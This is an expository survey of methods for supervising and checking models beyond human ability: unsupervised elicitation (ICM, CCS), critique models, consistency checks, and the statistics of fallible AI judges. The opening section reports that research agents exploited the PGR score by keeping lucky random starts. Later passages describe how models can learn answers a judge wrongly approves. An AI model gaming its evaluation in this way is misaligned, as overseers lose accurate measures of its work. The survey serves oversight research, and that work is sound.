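The largest reported gains come from methods that language models found. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences, with a student of 4 billion parameters and a supervisor of 0.5 billion. The best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on maths and code without changes to its design, while a second method worked on maths but failed on code.

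Correct labels still guided the agents' choice of method, so these results don't show that the problem is nearly solved. The agents never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time got back the PGR, which can't be calculated for work that nobody can mark. They also exploited this scoring, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping the lucky ones. When the researchers applied one of the better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They suspect that their way of asking the base model for its preferences was too simple.

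### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that trains a model without a supervisor. ICM starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It uses a base model to find the set of true/false labels that is most coherent as a whole, then trains the model on those labels.

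The first part of the score is mutual predictability. The model reads all the labelled claims except one and predicts the missing label. If D is the whole set of claims x with their labels y, then

P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled claims).

P(D) is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. Labelling every claim "true" is also a very predictable pattern, so the second part of the score, I(D), counts contradictions. For example, A can't be better than B if B is better than A, and two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The full score is

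U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its tests without doing what it is meant to do. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. The table shows the scores for four possible labellings with α = 50. The probabilities are invented, and each contradiction counts twice because the formula includes every pair in both orders.

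| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first labelling is correct. The second reverses every label and is just as consistent, so only the model's idea of harmlessness can lower its score. The third treats both honesty and hacking tests as harmless, which fits no familiar idea. With these numbers, though, labelling everything "true" gets the highest score, because multiplying P(D) by 50 makes the penalty for contradictions relatively small. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so the search also removes them directly.

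With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM therefore builds the set up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, preferably an unlabelled one that is logically related to a labelled one, and give it the label the model finds most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
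4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D) by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower the "temperature" T and return to step 2.

T begins at 10, so the search at first accepts a loss of 5 about 61% of the time. By the thousandth step T is about 1.3, and the search accepts the same loss only 2% of the time. Accepting some losses early helps the search escape a bad start. On one task, accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight initial labels were wrong.

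### How accurate the labels are

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Meta's Llama base models after training on labels from different sources. The model had 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other tasks. For helpfulness, each supervised label was one crowd worker's opinion of a pair, and each test label was the majority opinion of four people.

| Task | Supervised labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
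|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM's labels worked almost as well as correct labels and slightly better than the crowd's. The researchers also took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. These labels worked worse in prompts than ICM's did, probably because ICM's mistakes still fit the way the model represents the task, while random mistakes make the task harder to infer.

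The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this task relied on the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers, so the rule required them to have the same label. A model that was sure London was wrong would then label the other two correctly too. The rules for the other tasks don't reveal the answers in this way.

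Wen and colleagues chose the blog posts as a task on which models are "strongly superhuman". Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, tried to pick the post written by a man from each of 100 pairs, in which the other post was by a woman. They were right 60% of the time, while the model trained with ICM was right about 80% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 points, so the model's lead is probably real.

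But this is a narrow sense of "superhuman". The annotators weren't specialists in identifying authors, and someone who had studied the writing habits of thousands of bloggers might do much better. The task also has a known answer, because the bloggers stated their gender, and it requires no judgment of quality. Shrivastava and colleagues found that just asking the base model already gave about 75%, compared with the 65% Wen and colleagues measured. If so, there was little left for ICM to bring out. The result does show that the annotators' mistakes didn't limit a model that never learned from them.

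### An assistant without preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Their examples were too long to fit into one prompt, so they split the data into groups. For each group, they trained the model on the labels of all the other groups and had it relabel that group. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, according to which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with the reward model trained on these labels and the other with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

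The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety, and worse at maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were particularly good for maths and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, and people might have judged them differently.

On RewardBench, the Sonnet reward model trained with ICM was right about 79% of the time, somewhat less often than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. Much of the difference came from two difficult sets of questions, where most of the reward models tested did no better than chance but the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. Good labels therefore seem to add something that ICM's search didn't find. But a reward model trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs scored 6 points higher than one trained on only 512 human labels.

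ICM also can't find a standard that the model has no reason to connect with the task. The researchers tested this by imagining someone who loves poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", labelled that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, which is the right result because nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed this preference. So someone still has to specify the standard and check how the model interprets it.

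### Simpler ways to the same result

Much of ICM's success may come from showing the model examples, whatever their labels. Shrivastava and colleagues gave base models a few examples with random labels. This closed 53 to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the models must already have been able to do much of the task. The examples seem to have shown them what kind of task it was and how to answer.

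In bootstrapped prompting, the model first labels some examples without help. A sample of those labels goes into a prompt for labelling new examples, and a sample of the new labels goes into the next prompt. With contradictions removed after each round, this method closed 83 to 100% of the gap. Training on such labels closed 91 to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Bootstrapped prompting labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM needed hours for 256.

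Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results on two of the tasks, even with the published program and settings. On the helpfulness task, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with correct labels could stop the search when accuracy peaked, but the method is meant to work without them. Shrivastava and colleagues report that other researchers had similar problems.

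These experiments used about 2,000 training examples per task. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by around 10 more points. The label-free methods improved less, in most cases not at all, and some fell almost to chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger amounts of correct data teach the model something new. So a method that matches a model trained on 2,000 correct labels hasn't necessarily brought out everything a judge could learn to do.

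### Searching hidden states for truth

An older label-free method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), reads a model's hidden states instead of its answers. The probes described earlier learned from labelled texts, while CCS needs only claims that are either true or false. It adds "yes" to one copy of each claim and "no" to another, and subtracts the average hidden state of each group so that the word itself makes little difference. A probe then gives the two copies probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training lowers

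loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is lowest when one of them is 0. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 for both, which favors neither answer, gives 0.25. The loss doesn't show which end of the probe's scale means "true", so someone has to decide that separately.

In Wen and colleagues' tests, CCS reached 67% on maths, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on helpfulness, far below ICM. CCS can still be useful when combined with other methods. One of the weak-to-strong methods that the Claude agents found recovered 93% of the gap, partly by giving more weight to examples where CCS and the weak labels agreed.

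The weakness of CCS is that truth isn't the only thing that changes when "yes" becomes "no". If each question mentions a professor's opinion, for instance, only one of the two copies agrees with the professor. A probe that detects this agreement would have as low a loss as one that detects truth.

### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether this problem also affects other methods. They compared CCS, bootstrapped prompting and a simpler probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the hidden states of the "yes" and "no" copies differ most. They also trained a probe with correct labels on a very easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder ones. They didn't test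 ICM itself, but used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute that takes less compute.

One test used pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a sentence attributing one solution, chosen at random, to a professor. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think that a feature lowers accuracy more the more it stands out to the model.

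Two other tests used texts with more than one real feature. In the first, the model was prompted to judge whether a political statement was factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The second used Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites that people had rated for several kinds of incivility. The methods did well when the model was prompted to judge whether comments were toxic. When it was prompted to judge whether they were sexually explicit, every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting still matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

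The Civil Comments result is especially relevant to judges of text because most methods found whichever feature was more prominent, even though both features are clear to people and the prompt named the right one. If developers used such a method to identify correct peer reviews, and confident reviews resembled one another more than correct ones did, they might get a judge that detects confidence instead of correctness. Its labels would be consistent with one another, so developers couldn't detect the mistake from the labels alone.

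### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Most tests of these methods use about as many true claims as false ones. Real data is rarely so balanced, because most programs are harmless and most submitted proofs may be right, so Canavan and colleagues varied the proportions. CCS and the PCA probe did significantly worse than on balanced data when all the maths solutions in the training data were correct, but did as well or better when all of them were wrong. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance, because subtracting the averages should then remove the signal for truth along with the effect of the added word.

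They also tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from harmless ones. They measured this with the AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were harmless, no method that used them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained only on comparing numbers didn't use these sequences, so the mixture didn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

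Some questions have no right answer, or none that the model can know. A good judge should show less confidence about them. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, then measured what share of the total variation in the scores came from differences among the maths solutions:

share = ½ Var(maths) / Var(both together).

If the maths scores have a variance of 4, the political scores a variance of 1, and the averages are equal, the share is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Equal confidence about both gives 50%. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Their confidence was therefore a poor indicator of whether a question had an answer. The mixture is artificial, and some methods only learned to tell maths from politics, so the problem may differ with more natural data.

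### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more reliable. One was to train a probe on both the CCS loss and correct labels for the easy task. The CCS loss was meant to find features that matter in the difficult data, and the easy labels were meant to rule out those unrelated to truth.

The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, because a less prominent feature might be the right one even if the most prominent one is wrong. In one version, the probes voted, and any probe that disagreed with the others more than half the time had its vote reversed. In another, the probes that did best on the easy task counted for more.

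Both remedies sometimes helped. With a prompt for factual correctness, only combinations of PCA probes tracked correctness more than political leaning. But no version was reliable on all three challenges. A vote among probes can't correct an error that most of them share, and labels for comparing numbers may not rule out a feature such as toxicity, which is irrelevant to that task.

The researchers could detect these failures only because they had correct labels for every test. Without reliable labels for a superhuman model's work, developers would have to guess in advance which features might distract a judge, then build tests in which those features point to the wrong answer. Knowing where the judge's ability came from could help them narrow down which features to test.

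## How can a judge's verdicts be checked when people cannot check them?

A person who can't find a flaw in a long text may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. If so, a model could look for possible flaws and leave the final decision to people. OpenAI researchers tested this idea on summaries in 2022 and on computer programs in 2024.

### Helping people with critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the kingdom is in a video game. A reader who missed this can confirm it by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

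In one experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious.

The model's critiques helped people find more real flaws without making them noticeably more likely to believe false criticism. To test this, the researchers had other people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, so even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws. The writers of the summaries considered 73% of all the reported flaws valid when readers had worked alone, and 71% when they had help.

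A critic also can't help with a flaw it doesn't state. To measure this problem, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a pair of a model's answers. One was to take the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The other was to have the model criticise both answers and take the one with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by a person. For summaries, the ratings led to better choices than the critiques, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. This suggests that models detect some flaws without stating them. However, a model might also infer from the style that an answer is probably poor, without identifying what is wrong with it.

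In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of critiques. On programs in which ChatGPT had made a real error, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

But the models invented bugs much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques people wrote without a model.

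The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people find problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported one.

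Current models are probably much better critics than these, but a person may not understand their critiques of work that exceeds human ability. Saunders and colleagues propose training critics of critiques. *EnGRICH*, described in the section on training, already uses one model to check another's critiques.

Another layer of criticism helps only if it is easier to check than the layer below. The criticism "Step 400 divides by zero when n = 1" is easy to check even if the proof is very long. Saunders and colleagues give a plan to solve climate change as an example where the criticism does not get easier to check. Assessing the plan may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

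### Looking for contradictions

Two answers that contradict each other can't both be right, even if nobody knows the correct answer to either question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this to find errors in a model f. Each check has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where P is a relation between the questions and Q is a relation that must then hold between the answers. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

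The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but after the researchers played the move it recommended, its estimate fell to 0%. Having Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

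OpenAI's models of the time contradicted themselves much more often when forecasting. The table shows how often (in per cent) they broke three rules of probability by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for GPT-4 when prompted to consider each question together with its opposite.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
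| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

The new prompt helped with the rule it was meant for but not with the others. So a developer who trains a judge to pass particular checks can't assume that the judge has become more consistent in general.

Similar checks work for judges of text. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of reviews in both orders and changes its choice for 30 of them. If one review in each pair is better, one of the two verdicts on each of those 30 pairs must be wrong. At least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the judge's accuracy can't be above 85%. Nobody needs to know which reviews are better to calculate this.

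A lack of contradictions doesn't show that a judge is accurate, though. A judge that always picks the longer review gives the same verdict in both orders and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It would pass both checks and could still be wrong about most reviews. A judge that always picked the worse review would also pass both checks.

A judge must therefore be consistent to be right every time, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it is right. A judge can also be useful without being fully consistent, since Leela plays superhuman chess despite its contradictions. Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting a future model just because it passes simple checks. They also found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they searched for positions likely to cause them instead of picking positions at random, so finding few contradictions may only mean that the search wasn't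 thorough enough.

### Planted flaws and known answers

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a text and see whether the judge finds it. To train and test CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The programmers also had to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. People who rated the critiques could then check for the described bug, and they agreed with each other more often than when they had no description.

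People preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with planted bugs, compared with 63% on programs with real errors. The planted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to spot. A person had already caught the real errors, so they were easier to find than average. Neither set measures how well a critic finds errors that everyone has missed.

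The mix of flaws can greatly affect what share of them a judge finds. Suppose a judge of proofs finds 90% of wrong signs but only 30% of unjustified assumptions. It will find 60% of the flaws in a test with equal numbers of each. If nine out of ten real errors are unjustified assumptions and the rest are wrong signs, it will find only 36% of real errors.

A person could test a judge by planting a wrong sign in a proof, even without understanding the proof. This would be a useful test, since a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its mathematics manuscripts. But people can't plant a kind of mistake they have never thought of. A judge might also notice that someone has edited the text, yet miss the flaw. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited programs from unedited ones. This was difficult for small models, but larger ones did better.

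Tasks with known answers avoid the need for editing. Saunders and colleagues used four, including adding six-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles and answering reading-comprehension questions. A program could check both the answers and the critiques. The model's ratings led to better choices than its critiques in logic puzzles, as in summaries, but the critiques led to better choices in addition and reading comprehension. Testing only addition would have wrongly suggested that models can explain every flaw they detect, so a result on one task with known answers is a poor guide to open-ended text. Results that held across many different tasks would be a better guide, though predicting how a judge will do on superhuman work would still require extrapolating beyond those tasks.

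Even when researchers know where a flaw is, they still need a way to decide whether a critique describes it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges miss, a small language model made these decisions and no person audited them. The paper recommends giving more weight to the results that don't depend on that model.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful for estimating how many of a model's answers are good, if developers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Let θ be the true share of good answers, t the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f the share of faulty answers that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate is then

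pass rate = θt + (1 − θ)f,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. On a small sample with trusted labels, it passes 90% of the good answers and 40% of the faulty ones. The corrected share of good answers is (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 40%. So the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the corrected share.

The corrected share is only as accurate as the estimates of t and f. If the trusted sample contains 50 faulty answers, an error of 7 points in f would be typical. The corrected share would be 47% with f = 0.33 and 30% with f = 0.47. If the judge passes good and faulty answers equally often, t equals f and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

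*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using the trusted sample to put bounds on the judge's error rates. The method then looks for the values of θ, t and f that best explain all the labels together, keeping t and f within those bounds. For example, if a judge rejects 16 of 20 faulty answers, the bounds on its true rejection rate are 67% and 87%. More trusted labels make the bounds narrower.

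They tested the method on several datasets, including one where a Llama model judged whether another model's responses were unsafe. The mean squared error of the estimates was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when they grouped the responses by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. The gains were largest when there were few trusted labels. But if the bounds are wrong, the estimate will be biased. A mistake about how often the judge rejects good answers is especially harmful when faulty answers are rare. If 5% of answers are faulty, it causes 19 times as much bias as an equally large mistake about how often the judge rejects faulty ones.

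Both the simple formula and Shen and colleagues' method assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the trusted sample as on the remaining answers. This is doubtful if people can label only the easier answers. A model trained on the judge's verdicts may also learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly approves, which would make earlier estimates of the judge's error rates too low.

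The trusted labels must also be independent of the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 collections of code used to test a judge. A model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. If that model and the judge miss the same faults, the labels will make the judge look more accurate than it is, and the correction will not remove those errors.

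### How many labels a judge can save

A judge that is less capable than the models it assesses can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose two models answer 100 yes/no questions, and the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge gets 80 questions right, and so do both models. Of the other 20, Model A gets 5 right and Model B gets 15. When a model and the judge are both wrong on a yes/no question, their answers match. Model A therefore matches the judge on 95 questions and Model B on 85, so the judge ranks Model A higher although Model B got more questions right.

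Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens when there are only two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. They also found a less extreme version in practice. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably, even though Llama 3 70B had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

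A few trusted labels can correct the bias. One common method takes the judge's average score over many answers and adds its average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = average judge score + average of (true score − judge score).

Dorner and colleagues calculate the maximum number of trusted labels that any such method can save. Their limit applies to every method that is correct on average and treats the judge as a black box, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, n labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge give an estimate at most as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) labels alone.

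The main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't be greater than 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it assesses.

An example shows why such a judge helps so little. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge passes 855 of the right answers and 55 of the 100 wrong ones. The judge is correct on 855 + 45 answers, or 90%, but it rejects 45 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so only half of its rejections are justified. Here ρ² is about 0.18, so developers would still need about 820 labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels without the judge.

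In the experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the possible saving was nearly always less than half. The clearest exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving was larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts, but it stayed below half for models about as good as the judge.

A judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more when judging is much easier than answering. One that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce it to a quarter at best. The reduction therefore depends on the generation-verification gap, which varies greatly between tasks. Shen and colleagues' method isn't strictly subject to this limit, because it accepts a small bias, but it also needs trusted labels.

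Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to estimating a model's average score, so a judge that can't replace many labels could still write a critique that helps an expert find an error in a single answer. But the limit is a serious obstacle to assessing superhuman models with a weaker judge, because such a judge can replace at most half of the labels, and people may not be able to supply the rest.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

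Using several judges reduces only the errors they don't share, so even a partial overlap limits how much they help. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and all three are always wrong about the same 15% of texts. If their other mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more judges that are wrong about the same texts could not raise the majority vote's accuracy above 85%.

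Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It builds on an older measure that works like Cohen's kappa. For example, two judges that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of texts by chance. If they actually do so on 90% of texts, the older measure is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. CAPA also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how probable they consider each answer.

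Across more than 100 models with publicly available weights, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a panel of the best judges may be little better than a single one. Goel and colleagues warn that people may come to rely more on such judges as the judges' blind spots become harder for people to detect.

Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after researchers accounted for the models' actual performance, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*. A judge from a different developer may therefore still favour a model that shares its mistakes.

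Choosing the panel of judges separately for each text can help. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues built such a system at the bank Wells Fargo with a pool of ten models. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate from a text's length, complexity and topic whether the model's score would be close to a human expert's. The system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by it. Its scores matched people's more closely than the scores of single judges or fixed panels did. In two representative tasks, panels of about five to eight judges worked best, and larger ones did slightly worse.

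But the system uses human scores to determine which judges are reliable, so it can't detect errors that the judges share with the people who supplied the scores. This would be a particular problem if Huang and colleagues are right that models learn to judge from reviews and comments. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their judges could have learned the same bad habits from the same reviewers.

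Disagreement within a panel still shows that at least one judge is wrong and that the text needs a closer look. Unanimous verdicts are harder to interpret, since judges may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Developers could measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong on difficult tasks with known answers before relying on such verdicts for work that nobody can check.
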